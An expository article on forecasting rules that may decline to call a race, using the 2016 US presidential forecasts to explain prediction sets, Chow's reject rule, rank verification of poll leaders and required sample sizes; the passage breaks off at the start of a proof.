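# When to Withhold a Forecast: Prediction Rules That Abstain, and Bounds on the Chance of a Wrong Call

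## Naming a winner, giving a probability, or making no call

An election forecaster can name a winner, give every candidate a probability, or decline to call the contest because the evidence does not separate the front-runners. Most published forecasts name a favourite or print a probability. Declining is rarer, but there is a statistical theory for it. A forecaster can follow a rule that allows a call only when the evidence is strong enough, and can bound how often the rule leads to a wrong call. The theory covers any question with a finite list of possible answers, such as which of several diseases a patient has. The statisticians Crane and Martin proposed it for elections in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017), after a race in which the best-known forecasters had all favoured the loser.

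### The forecasts of November 2016

A candidate for US president needs 270 electoral votes, which are divided among the states, and nearly every state awards all of its votes to whoever wins there. By the morning of 8 November 2016, several websites had used statistical models of the polls to publish a probability that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump. Crane and Martin quote 72% from FiveThirtyEight, the forecaster Nate Silver's site, 98% from the Huffington Post, and 99% from the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang. *Lost in a Gallup*, a history of polling failures published by UC Press, has almost the same numbers, with FiveThirtyEight at 71.4%.

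Crane and Martin give the New York Times forecast for Clinton as 91% in two places and 85% in a third. The New York Times (2016) stopped updating its forecast page on Election Day, and the archived copy has Clinton at 85% and Trump at 15%, so 85% is the final figure. The difference could matter, because a forecaster who rules out any candidate with a chance of 10% or less would rule out Trump using the 91% figure but not the 85% one. For the Princeton forecast, people remember 99%, but Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, gave 93% on the morning of Election Day under a revised assumption about polling error.

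In 2016, Trump won states worth 306 electoral votes to Clinton's 232. The pollsters' professional association commissioned a review of the year's polls, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023), which put Trump's combined margin in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin at 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. The national polls had Clinton ahead by about 3 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.

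### Wrong, or unlucky?

On Election Day, Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) contrasted Wang's estimate of a 99% or higher chance of a Clinton win with Silver's estimate in the low 70s. Two days after the vote, a New York Times story headlined "How Data Failed Us in Calling an Election" chastised forecasters for getting the contest wrong, as Literary Hub's *How Pollsters Got the 2016 Election So Wrong* recounts. Irizarry (2016), in *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, argued that Silver "got it right", because he had given Trump about a 30% chance and events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Irizarry was resisting what Gardner, in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, calls the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy", which is marking a probability forecast wrong whenever the less likely thing happens.

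Nautilus' *How to Improve Political Forecasts* questions how a probability forecast can ever be right if an upset cannot make it wrong. Crane and Martin make the same complaint, noting that Silver won praise in 2008 and 2012, when the favourites won, and again in 2016, when the favourite lost.

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 0.28 probability of winning, the Times gave him 0.15, and Princeton gave him 0.01. His win therefore favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Princeton's by 28 to 1, but over the Times's by less than 2 to 1. This single result is strong evidence against Princeton's forecast but barely distinguishes between the other two.

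The 99% did rest on a mistake. Right after the election, Wang wrote in *Looking ahead* (2016) that he had misjudged the correlated error by a factor of five. Correlated error is the part of polling error that shifts the polls in many states in the same direction. He later said in *The New Gilded Age, By The Numbers* that he had set it below one percentage point, and that setting it at two points would have given Clinton a 68% chance. The forecasts differed in little else. Drew Linzer pointed out on the forecasting site Votamatic that every poll-based model had the same best guess, in which Clinton won the same states and 323 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less but did not read them as more favorable to Trump. Pavel Atanasov and Regina Joseph, who scored several of the forecasts in Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate* (2016), also blamed overconfidence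 more than a lean towards the Democrats.

In *Election surprise, and Three ways of thinking about probability*, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted that an unlikely result does not prove a probability wrong, but added that the polling error behind it had causes and that forecasters should find them. This seems the best position in the dispute. Kennedy and colleagues found some of those causes. Many state polls had too many college graduates in their samples and did not correct for it. Also, about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and they favored Trump heavily.

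### One close race, three answers

X stands for the evidence a forecaster holds, mostly polls, and Y for the outcome, which nobody knows yet. Y has a finite list of possible values, which for the 2016 election are in practice C for Clinton and T for Trump. A point prediction turns X into one name, however weak the evidence. A probability forecast turns X into a number for each name, and the numbers add up to 1. A forecaster who may abstain turns X into a prediction set, which is the list of names that X does not rule out. The forecaster calls the race for Clinton if the set is {C} and makes no call if it is {C, T}.

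Forecasters gave all three kinds of answer for North Carolina in 2016. Daily Kos (2016) had Clinton ahead 46 to 45 in its polling average there and gave her a 75% chance of winning the state. The Crystal Ball newsletter of the University of Virginia's Center for Politics (2016) named a winner in every state. Its editors thought North Carolina and Ohio were the two hardest calls and decided "to just split them", giving Ohio to Trump and, by implication, North Carolina to Clinton. The Cook Political Report's last map, reproduced in Booker's *Cook Electoral College Ratings* (2016), made no call in North Carolina or Florida, listing both as toss-ups. 270toWin's *Final Tally of Electoral Map Forecasts* (2016) shows a similar split among other forecasters, some of whom had Florida, North Carolina and New Hampshire leaning to Clinton while others still had them as toss-ups.

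Trump won North Carolina. The Crystal Ball's call was wrong, Daily Kos's 75% can't be judged right or wrong from one result, and Cook made no error there because it made no call. The Crystal Ball's editors saw little to separate the candidates in either state, but they had to name a winner, so they chose one by a method that had nothing to do with North Carolina. Although Cook abstained on two states, its map still put 278 electoral votes in Clinton's column, more than the 270 she needed, so in effect it wrongly called the national election for her.

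A forecaster can also publish odds and abstain. Crane's own forecast for 2024, which Gelman's blog quotes in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), made Trump about a 2-to-1 favourite, and somebody holding those odds could quite consistently decline to call the race. (Whether good odds make the abstention redundant is a separate argument.)

### What a 72% forecast promises

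*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) describes forecasts as calibrated when events occur as often as the forecaster predicts. If a calibrated forecaster gives the favourite a 72% chance in each of 100 races, about 72 of the favourites should win. A forecaster who names the favourite as the winner every time should therefore expect to be wrong in about 28 races. Far fewer misses over a long run would show that 72% was too low.

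Irizarry put this too strongly in writing that a forecaster who calls ten elections at 70% and gets them all right must have had the 70% wrong. Ten successes in a row at 70% have probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, which is suspicious but possible. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard error for ten independent forecasts at 70%, which would take 40 years of presidential elections to collect, as √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so any success rate from roughly 50% to 90% is consistent with a calibrated forecaster.

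State results help less than one might hope. Suppose a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, with the same chance of being right every time, and let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result and ρ the correlation between results in the same year. Grimmer and colleagues show that the forecaster's measured accuracy then has variance

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If the correlation is 0.3, for example, fifty states in one year provide about as much information as three independent contests. Under generous assumptions, Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin.

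Calibration is hard to check, and it doesn't limit how often a named favourite loses. If every race is close, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always names the favourite will be wrong nearly half the time. Crane and Martin want a limit that the forecaster chooses beforehand.

### What counts as an error

Call the limit α, the level, and set it at 0.05 for the sake of example. Write S(X) for the prediction set that a rule produces from the evidence. The rule is valid at level α if

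P(Y is not in S(X)) ≤ α.

This probability is taken over both the evidence and the outcome, so it describes how the rule performs across contests, not the chance of error in the race at hand. An error occurs when the set omits the true winner. With two candidates, that means a wrong call, since a set containing both always includes the winner. With three or more, a forecast can also be wrong without making a call. If a forecaster narrows a primary to {A, B} and C wins, the forecast is in error even though it didn't name a winner.

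Three different error figures follow, and they are easy to confuse. The invented results below are for a forecaster who covers 100 contests with three candidates each.

| | Winner in the set | Winner left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call (one name) | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No call (two or three names) | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| All contests | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Set coverage is the share of all contests in which the set contained the winner, 95 out of 100. The overall wrong-call rate is the number of wrong calls divided by the number of contests, 4 out of 100. The error among calls is the number of wrong calls divided by the number of calls, 4 out of 40, or 10%. A newspaper reader who sees only the calls therefore sees one wrong call in ten, even though the record is consistent with a rule that is valid at level 0.05. The overall rate is lower because its denominator includes the 60 abstentions. It equals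 the call rate, which is the share of contests in which the forecaster makes a call, times the error among calls. Here, 40% times 10% gives 4%.

A 5% limit on wrong calls is no easier to verify than calibration. Gelman and colleagues note that a one-in-twenty event should occur about once in 80 years of presidential elections. Any such guarantee for a presidential forecast therefore depends on its assumptions.

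### Relevant data, a sound model, a valid prediction

Crane and Martin think that people should judge an analysis on principle, before the result is known, and they set three requirements. The data must be relevant to the question. The model must be sound, meaning it accounts for the ways the data can vary or mislead. The prediction must be valid, meaning the forecaster can justify it to someone who accepts the model. The bound at level α makes this last requirement precise.

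Polls are relevant to an election if the people who answer tell the truth and resemble the people who vote. After the election, Wang blamed the polls, at least in part. Crane and Martin compare this to a physicist blaming an electron, because the polls are the data and the modeller's job is to allow for their faults. The comparison is a little harsh on forecasters, who could not examine most of the state polls in detail, but polls had been wrong before, and a model can allow for an error without knowing its cause. Natalie Jackson, who built the Huffington Post's model, later explained in an article for the Center for Politics that she had refused to add sources of error she considered subjective. Her model's uncertainty shrank as Election Day approached, and its estimate of Clinton's chance of winning rose from 84% in early October to 98%, even as some polls showed the race tightening.

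A valid rule can still make wrong calls too often if its model is unsound, because the bound on its errors holds only under that model. Daily Kos listed Michigan and Pennsylvania among the states where Clinton had a 99% chance. A forecaster who trusted those numbers would have called both states for her at any ordinary level, and both calls would have been wrong even though the mathematics was correct.

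On the third requirement, Crane and Martin criticize Silver's wording. On 24 October, with Clinton's chance of winning at 83% to 85%, Silver wrote that she would "probably" be the next president. On 8 November, with her chance at 72%, he wrote "most likely". Crane and Martin look for a rule that converts the number into a phrase and find none. The wording matters because readers handle win probabilities badly. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which such forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. Crane and Martin agree that anyone who had to pick a winner should have picked Clinton. But they argue that "nothing forces Silver, or any one else, to make such a choice", and that a forecaster may reasonably declare the race too close to call. This is plainly true for a publisher, but less so for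 a campaign that must decide by Friday whether to send its candidate to Michigan.

### The rule that never calls

A forecaster can meet any limit on errors by never making a call. For example, a rule that reports {C, T} in every two-candidate race, regardless of the polls, is valid at every level. Its set coverage is 100% and its overall wrong-call rate is zero. Its error rate among calls is undefined because it makes none.

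If the polls carry no information, so that each candidate's probability is one half whatever the value of X, Crane and Martin's bound holds for every α below one half, but "in a trivial way". Abstaining is right in that case. But a rule that still abstained when one candidate led by 30 points would also make no wrong calls, so the bound would hold for it too. The call rate distinguishes the two situations, so a forecaster who advertises a low error rate should publish the call rate alongside it.

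Even the two together don't rule out a forecaster whose calls are often wrong. A forecaster could ignore the polls, abstain in 90% of two-candidate races chosen at random, and toss a coin to name a winner in the rest. The call rate would be 10%, and half of the calls would be wrong, but the rule would still be valid at level 0.05 because it leaves out the winner in only 5% of all races.

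## Deciding whether a sample shows who is ahead

In the simplest version of the problem, a pollster wants to know who has more support in the whole electorate on the day of the poll, rather than predict a later result. The pollster draws a simple random sample, in which every voter has the same chance of selection, and everyone selected answers truthfully. The sample can then mislead only through chance in who was selected. Statisticians have studied this case since the 1950s, and several of their rules allow the pollster not to name a leader.

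### Ahead, behind, or not yet determined

The usual textbook test checks whether the sample is compatible with an exact tie between the candidates. But hardly anyone believes that millions of voters split exactly evenly, and ruling out a tie doesn't in itself settle who leads. Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, proposed dropping the hypothesis of a tie and having the researcher conclude that A leads, that B leads, or that the direction is not yet determined, which is an abstention. Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, trace the option of abstaining to Bahadur, who suggested in 1952 that researchers without a significant result should reserve judgement.

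The error to limit is then a directional error, which means saying that the trailing candidate is ahead. Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx studied such errors under the name "Type S" (for sign), and Gelman accepts in *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) that people do read their results this way.

Suppose Clinton is ahead in the electorate. Then the only wrong call is one for Trump. A two-sided 5% test makes a call only when the sample lead is so large that, if the electorate were tied, a lead at least that large for either candidate would appear in at most 5% of samples. Leads for Trump account for half of that 5%. Since Clinton is ahead, large Trump leads are even rarer, so the test wrongly calls the race for Trump at most 2.5% of the time. The same bound applies to wrong calls for Clinton if Trump is ahead.

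Take a poll of 1,000 people in which 530 choose Clinton and 470 choose Trump. In a tied race, the lead in such a poll would average zero and have a standard deviation of √1000, or 31.6 people. Clinton's lead of 60 is therefore

z = 60/√1000 ≈ 1.90

standard deviations from a tie. The two-sided 5% test requires 1.96, or a lead of 62, so it withholds the call. A rule that allows a 5% directional error requires only 1.645, or a lead of just over 52, so it makes the call. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the permitted error differs. A pollster who uses the two-sided test and quotes a 5% risk of naming the wrong leader has overstated the risk at least twofold, and the extra caution costs calls. If Clinton's true support is 53%, the two-sided test calls the race for her in slightly under half of all such polls, and the 5% directional rule does so in about 60%.

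If the candidates are exactly tied, it is wrong to call either one ahead, yet the cut-off of 1.645 produces such a call in 10% of samples. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, chooses the test according to what the pollster claims. A pollster who claims that Clinton is strictly ahead needs the two-sided test to limit the chance of error to 5%. One who claims only that she has at least as much support as Trump can use 1.645, because that claim is true in a tie. The distinction hardly matters in a large electorate, and 1.645 seems the right cut-off for a pollster whose stated limit is 5%.

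Neither cut-off helps much when the race is very close. Rice and Krakauer assign a penalty of 0 to a correct call, 1 to a directional error and α/2 to an abstention. With α at 0.05, a wrong call is 40 times as bad as an abstention. They find that the two-sided test then does worse on average than always abstaining if it detects the lead in less than about 12% of samples. For a poll of 1,000 in a two-way race, this happens when the true lead is below roughly 2.5 points, because more than one in 40 of the test's few calls is then wrong.

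### Crowded races

With ten candidates, somebody will top the poll even if all ten have equal support. The pollster also decides which candidate to test after seeing who came first, and that candidate has probably had some luck. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, call this the "winner's curse".

In 1954 Bechhofer treated the problem as one of planning, in which the experimenter decides which differences matter and how probable a correct ranking should be, then calculates how many observations to take. *A Single-sample multiple-decision procedure for selecting the multinomial event* (Bechhofer, Elmaghraby and Morse, 1957) adapted this approach to counts, such as votes. The pollster chooses a probability P* and a ratio θ* in advance, then takes a sample large enough that the poll's leader is the true leader with probability at least P*, provided the true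 leader has at least θ* times the runner-up's support. The procedure guarantees nothing for races closer than θ*, which form the "indifference zone".

The pollster chooses a sample size large enough for the hardest race outside the zone. *Selecting the Most Probable Category* (Jin, 2011), which describes software for these calculations, gives the shares in that race. With k candidates, the leader has θ*/(θ* + k − 1) and each of the others has 1/(θ* + k − 1). If θ* is 1.2 and P* is 0.95, the hardest race between two candidates is 54.5% to 45.5%, and the pollster needs about 325 respondents. With three candidates, the leader has 37.5% and the others have 31.25% each, and the pollster needs about 640.

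This procedure is useful for deciding how large a poll to commission, but not for deciding whether to make a call. It always names a leader, and the pollster doesn't know whether the race lies inside the zone, where that choice may be little better than a coin toss. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, showed how to strengthen Bechhofer's guarantee slightly without making a correct decision less likely. With two candidates, even the trailing candidate is within the ratio θ* of the leader when the race is inside the zone, so the pollster can always claim that the person named is either ahead or close behind.

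Shanti Gupta, in work from 1956 to 1965, removed the zone and allowed the answer to be a group of candidates. *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (Gupta and Panchapakesan, 1971) describes a form of the rule that keeps every candidate whose result is within a distance d of the top one. The statistician chooses d so that the group contains the true leader with probability at least P*, however close the race. The group is a prediction set for who leads now, with α equal to 1 − P*. Gupta and Nagel worked out d for poll counts in 1967. Hung and Fithian explain that the worst case is usually two tied candidates with all the votes between them, which makes d about 1.645√n for a sample of n at the 5% level. In a poll of 1,000 people, the rule keeps every candidate within 52 votes of the top.

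*An Integrated Formulation for Selecting the Most Probable Multinomial Cell* (Chen, 1988) combines the two approaches. Its rule names the leader if the lead over the runner-up exceeds a constant c, and otherwise returns a group of at least two candidates. In Chen's tables, with three candidates and 15 observations, raising c from 1 to 3 lowers the guaranteed chance of naming a leader who has twice the runner-up's support from 64% to 41%. In closer races, where a group containing the leader also counts as correct, the same change raises the guaranteed chance of a correct answer from 60% to 74% (with d at 2). Real polls use larger samples, which reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it.

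### When comparing the top two is enough

Hung and Fithian showed that the pollster can often compare only the top two candidates. Their example is a Quinnipiac University poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, published on 1 February 2016, with Trump on 31%, Ted Cruz on 24%, Marco Rubio on 17% and the rest far behind. Treating the percentages as raw counts gives Trump 276 votes and Cruz 214. If the two men had equal support, each of those 490 votes would be equally likely to go to either of them, and a split at least as uneven as 276 to 214 would have probability 0.006. This is the p-value, and since it is below 0.05, the test verifies Trump as the leader among all the candidates, with no further correction for how many there were.

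The test needs no correction for the number of candidates. A false verification can happen only if someone other than the true leader tops the poll. Hung and Fithian show that, for each such candidate, the chance of a false verification given that they came top is at most α. Only one candidate can come top in a poll, so the overall chance is also at most α. Knowing that a candidate beat the runner-up removes half of the coin-toss distribution and so doubles the probability of a large lead, but the two-sided test already allows for that. Candidates further down don't matter because, under the theorem's conditions, the comparison with the runner-up always gives the largest p-value.

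Those conditions are as follows.

- The data come from an exponential family, a broad class of probability models that includes the counts from a simple random sample.
- The part of the model's formula that doesn't involve the candidates' true support treats all candidates alike and never increases as the counts become more uneven. Mathematicians call this Schur-concavity. For a poll, this part is the number of orders in which the same answers could have arrived, which is largest when the counts are even.
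- The pollster breaks ties for first place at random.

Sood found two mistakes in the details of Hung and Fithian's work. They wrote that with k candidates the pollster could relax the level by a factor of k/(k − 1). This is wrong for the claim that the winner is strictly ahead, because if two candidates are tied and the others have no chance, the unrelaxed test already errs with probability exactly α. The relaxation does work for the weaker claim that nobody has more support than the winner. Sood also gave an example, with three groups of four trials each, in which their treatment of ties pushes the error above α for a particular winner. In a poll of 1,000, ties for first place are rare enough that this second mistake should make little difference.

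Now suppose a poll of 1,000 has one candidate on 340, another on 300, and the remaining 360 respondents scattered among others. Only the 640 votes for the top two count, so

z = 40/√640 ≈ 1.58,

and there is no call, since this is below 1.645 as well as 1.96. With the same 640 votes between them, the leader would need to be ahead by 1.96 × √640, or 49.6, which in whole votes means 345 to 295. (The exact coin-toss calculation is slightly stricter and requires 346 to 294.)

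The required lead shrinks as the top two candidates' combined vote shrinks, whereas Gupta and Nagel's distance depends only on the sample size and the number of candidates. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) gives a newer subset rule for large samples, designed to find which machine-learning algorithm wins most often across a set of test problems. At the 5% level, it keeps every contender whose share is within 2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the top share p. The table applies all three rules to the poll above and to a more fragmented one.

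| Top two in a poll of 1,000 | Actual lead | Lead needed: Hung and Fithian | Lead needed: Gupta and Nagel (approx.) | Lead needed: Painsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 and 300 | 40 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| 200 and 150 | 50 | 36.7 | 52.0 | 49.6 |

None of the rules makes a call in the first poll. In the second, the top-two test makes one by a comfortable margin, Painsky's rule barely makes one, and Gupta and Nagel's rule doesn't. Hung and Fithian report a similar advantage for their test in a poll of 50 people where one candidate has 30% support and nine others share the rest equally. It verifies the leader about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for Gupta and Nagel's rule. When there is no call, the pollster can still use subset selection to see which candidates remain in contention.

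The top-two shortcut can fail badly if some candidates are measured more precisely than others. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five contenders. Four have precise measurements and nearly equal true values. The fifth is slightly better than all of them, but its measurement is so noisy that it can easily land below third place. Comparing the top two then gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ in favour of the wrong winner, and a nominal 5% test errs at least 34.4% of the time. The paper's replacement test compares the apparent winner with every rival and uses the largest p-value, here 0.42, so it makes no call. A party could have this problem if it compared possible nominees using separate polls of very different sizes.

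Most pollsters also weight their raw counts to make the sample look more like the electorate, as Quinnipiac did in Iowa, and weighted counts don't behave like simple coin tosses. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) extends the method to normally distributed estimates whose errors can differ in size and be correlated in any way, so it seems better suited to weighted polls.

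### How many people to ask

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares of the top two candidates, and let m = p₁ − p₂ be the lead. If everyone else is well behind, the candidate who tops the poll is the true leader with probability 95% when the sample size is about

n = 1.645² × (p₁ + p₂ − m²)/m².

A race at 34% to 30% needs about 1,080 respondents. The table covers two-candidate races, and its last column gives the sample size at which a pollster who abstains unless z reaches 1.96 would call the race correctly four times in five.

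| True lead | Sample to name the leader with 5% error, never abstaining | Sample for the two-sided 5% test to make the correct call 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 | 780 |
| 6 points | 750 | 2,200 |
| 4 points | 1,700 | 4,900 |
| 2 points | 6,800 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 27,000 | 78,000 |

Halving the lead quadruples the sample needed to tell who is ahead. Trump's combined margin in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin in 2016 was under 0.6% of the vote, and a perfect random sample would have needed more than 80,000 people to identify the leader there with a 5% chance of error. Cutting that chance tenfold, to 0.5%, multiplies the sample by only about 2.5.

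Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, study the same question for many voting systems. They measure closeness by the smallest number of votes that would have to change to alter the winner, which in a two-candidate race is about half the lead. If that number is at least a fraction ε of all votes, and δ is the acceptable chance of error, a plurality election (most votes wins) requires a sample on the order of (1/ε²) × log(1/δ). Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, adds that this sample size doesn't depend on the number of candidates or voters, so a close race for mayor takes as large a sample as an equally close race for president. Dey and Narahari prove in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) that any method of estimating the margin from randomly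 sampled votes needs a sample that grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

The required sample size depends on the lead, which the pollster doesn't yet know. A pollster who is allowed to abstain can still choose a sample size the budget allows, apply the test once, and make no call if the lead in the sample is too small. Adding respondents and retesting until z passes 1.96 would break the error limit, because each extra test adds another chance of a wrong call.

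### A lead is not a result

Cruz won the Iowa caucuses, which took place on the day Quinnipiac published its poll. The top-two test had verified Trump's lead with a p-value of 0.006, and Hung and Fithian's more cautious lower bound put his support at least 7.5% above Cruz's in relative terms. Their theorem limits only the errors that come from random sampling, so Cruz's win doesn't refute it. The Republicans who turned out may have differed from those who answered the poll, and some may have changed their minds in the last few days. Polls also have non-sampling error, which a larger sample would not remove, so Quinnipiac could have questioned every Republican in Iowa the week before and still found Trump ahead.

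## Turning win probabilities into a call or an abstention

Trump led the Iowa poll but lost the caucuses, so testing who is ahead in the polls is not enough to call an election. Even with a model that accounts for the polls' faults and gives each candidate a probability of winning, a forecaster must decide how high the favourite's probability has to be before making a call. One way is to weigh how bad a wrong call would be against how bad an abstention would be. Crane and Martin instead rule out every candidate whose probability is very small and make a call if only one remains. In a two-candidate race, both methods give the same rule. In a larger field they can differ, and ruling out candidates one at a time can then produce wrong calls far more often than the stated level allows.

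### What an abstention costs

The cost method comes from work on machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied characters blurred by worn printing or by noise in the reading device, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost when the machine may refuse to read a character.

The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of the likeliest outcome, w the cost of a wrong call and a the cost of an abstention, and let a correct call cost nothing. A call for the likeliest outcome is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × w. A call for any other outcome costs at least as much, because it is at least as likely to be wrong. An abstention costs a for certain. The forecaster should therefore make the call when

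1 − p ≤ a/w.

Under Chow's rule, an editor who thinks a wrong call is 20 times as bad as no call should call a race only if the favourite has at least a 95% chance of winning. Rice and Krakauer's penalties, which made a wrong call 40 times as bad, would raise the threshold to 97.5%. In a two-candidate race the favourite always has at least a 50% chance, so someone who thinks an abstention is at least half as bad as an error never needs to abstain.

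The rule also shows what a forecaster must believe to justify a call. With FiveThirtyEight's 72% for Clinton, a call made sense only if a wrong call was at most about 3.6 times as bad as an abstention. The limit is 6.7 times for the New York Times's final 85%, 50 for the Huffington Post's 98% and 100 for Princeton's 99% (or 14 with Wang's revised 93%).

Some wrong calls may be worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any table of penalties. The forecaster calculates the expected penalty for each possible call and makes the call with the lowest, unless that exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for abstaining, 20 for wrongly naming Clinton and 10 for wrongly naming Trump. If Clinton has a 94% chance of winning, calling the race for her has an expected penalty of 0.06 × 20, or 1.2, so the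 forecaster abstains. If Trump has a 94% chance, calling it for him has an expected penalty of only 0.6, so the forecaster makes the call.

A strict bar doesn't have to mean constant abstention. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derive a limit from the fact that the rule abstains only where the favourite's chance of losing is above a/w. If favourites lose 2% of all races and a/w is 0.05, the forecaster can abstain in at most 0.02/0.05, or 40%, of them. (If favourites lose 5% or more, this limit is 100% and says nothing.)

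The later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed how to compute the error rate from the way the abstention rate changes with the threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 95% to 94% adds three calls per hundred races. The favourite in each of those three races has a 5% to 6% chance of losing, so the change adds between 0.15 and 0.18 expected wrong calls. Adding up such steps from 100% down to any threshold gives the overall wrong-call rate at that threshold, before any results are known. The calculation relies on the probabilities being accurate.

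### Fixing the error rate instead

Many forecasters would struggle to say how much harm an abstention does. Franc and colleagues point out that the harm from errors and the harm from abstentions may not even be measured in the same units. A newspaper might measure an error in lost trust and an abstention in lost readers. A forecaster can instead cap the error rate among calls and make as many calls as the cap allows, or set a minimum call rate and make the error rate among calls as low as possible.

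Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that all three versions lead to the same class of rules. The forecaster makes a call when the chance of error is below some threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random among races that fall exactly on it. Suppose a rule called a race with a 20% chance of error and abstained in one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two would leave the call rate unchanged and reduce the expected number of errors. The best rule therefore calls the most certain races first, and the forecaster only has to decide where to stop.

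The stopping point can be surprising. Take 100 races and a target of 5% error among calls.

| Races | Favourite's chance | Expected wrong calls if the forecaster calls them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 92% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 70% | 6.0 |

Calling the first 80 races gives 2.9 expected errors, or 3.6% of the calls. This is below the 5% target, so the forecaster can also call each of the races at 70% with probability 0.22. Doing so adds an average of 4.4 calls and 1.3 errors, bringing the error rate among calls to exactly 5%. The threshold for calling a race is then a 30% chance of error, six times the target. Under Chow's rule with a/w at 0.05, the forecaster would call only the 50 safest races and expect 1% of those calls to be wrong.

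Setting a target error rate therefore also implies how bad an abstention is relative to an error. In this example, the 5% target leads to the same calls as counting an abstention as 30% as bad as an error, and few editors who asked for "5% error" would expect to publish calls with a 30% chance of being wrong. In *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, Balsubramani (2016) finds a similar equivalence when the true probabilities are unknown and the forecaster has only a group of imperfect predictors and limits on how often each one errs. The best achievable trade-off between errors and abstentions is the same whether the forecaster assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention or caps how often abstentions occur.

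### Ruling out the improbable

People disagree about whether a probability of 72% describes a frequency, a degree of belief or a fair betting price. Crane and Martin would rather not have to settle that, so they want a rule that requires interpreting only small probabilities. They write that a 40% chance is too large for anyone to predict comfortably that the event won't happen, but that one may well be comfortable predicting this when the chance is 0.1%.

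They base this on Cournot's principle, which holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot’s Principle to Market Efficiency*, traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli, whose 1713 book treated very probable events as "morally certain". In 1843 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. He also made the bolder claim that probability theory is tied to the world only by ruling out such events. Maurice Fréchet, who named the principle in 1949, distinguished a strong form, in which the improbable event will not happen on the one occasion in question, from a weak form, in which it will happen only rarely over many repetitions.

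The usual objection to Cournot's principle is that every ticket in a lottery has a tiny chance of winning, yet one of them wins. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, reports that many mathematicians and philosophers now think this objection decisive, and quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms calling the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer answers that a lottery offers too many high probabilities to predict them all, so a forecaster should turn only a few simple ones into predictions, and do so in advance. In ERCIM News, Shafer restates the principle in terms of betting. If a forecaster's probabilities have consistently withstood a certain strategy for betting against them, one may predict that they will withstand a similar strategy.

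The principle also seems a poor fit for a level like 0.05. According to the 2006 history, Georges-Louis Buffon put moral certainty at 9,999 chances in 10,000, and Émile Borel considered a probability of one in a million negligible on the human scale. One-in-twenty events are common, so only the weak form is believable at that level, and it supports a claim about a long series of calls rather than confidence that this particular underdog will lose. Crane and Martin's formal results are also of the weak kind, since they bound the probability of an error without ruling it out.

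### The threshold set and its guarantee

Write π(y) for the model's probability, given the evidence X, that candidate y wins. Crane and Martin define the prediction set at level α as

S(X) = {all y with π(y) > α}.

The forecaster keeps every candidate whose chance of winning is above α and rules out the rest. With two candidates, the forecaster keeps only the favourite when the other's chance is α or less. That chance is the probability that a call for the favourite is wrong, so this is Chow's rule with a/w equal to α. A forecaster who chooses α = 0.05 implicitly treats a wrong call as 20 times as bad as an abstention.

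Two propositions show when the set is valid, meaning that it leaves out the true winner with probability at most α.

**Proposition 1.** The set is valid at level α if P(π(Y) ≤ α) ≤ α.

Here π(Y) is the probability that the forecast gave to the eventual winner, such as FiveThirtyEight's 0.28 for Trump. The set omits the winner Y exactly when π(Y) ≤ α, so a bound on the probability of either event is also a bound on the probability of the other.

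**Proposition 2.** Suppose π comes from the same model that defines P. Each possible body of evidence gives a list of the candidates' nonzero probabilities. Let A be the lowest value that the second-smallest entry in this list takes over all possible evidence. Then the condition in Proposition 1 holds for every α below A.

The proof has four steps.

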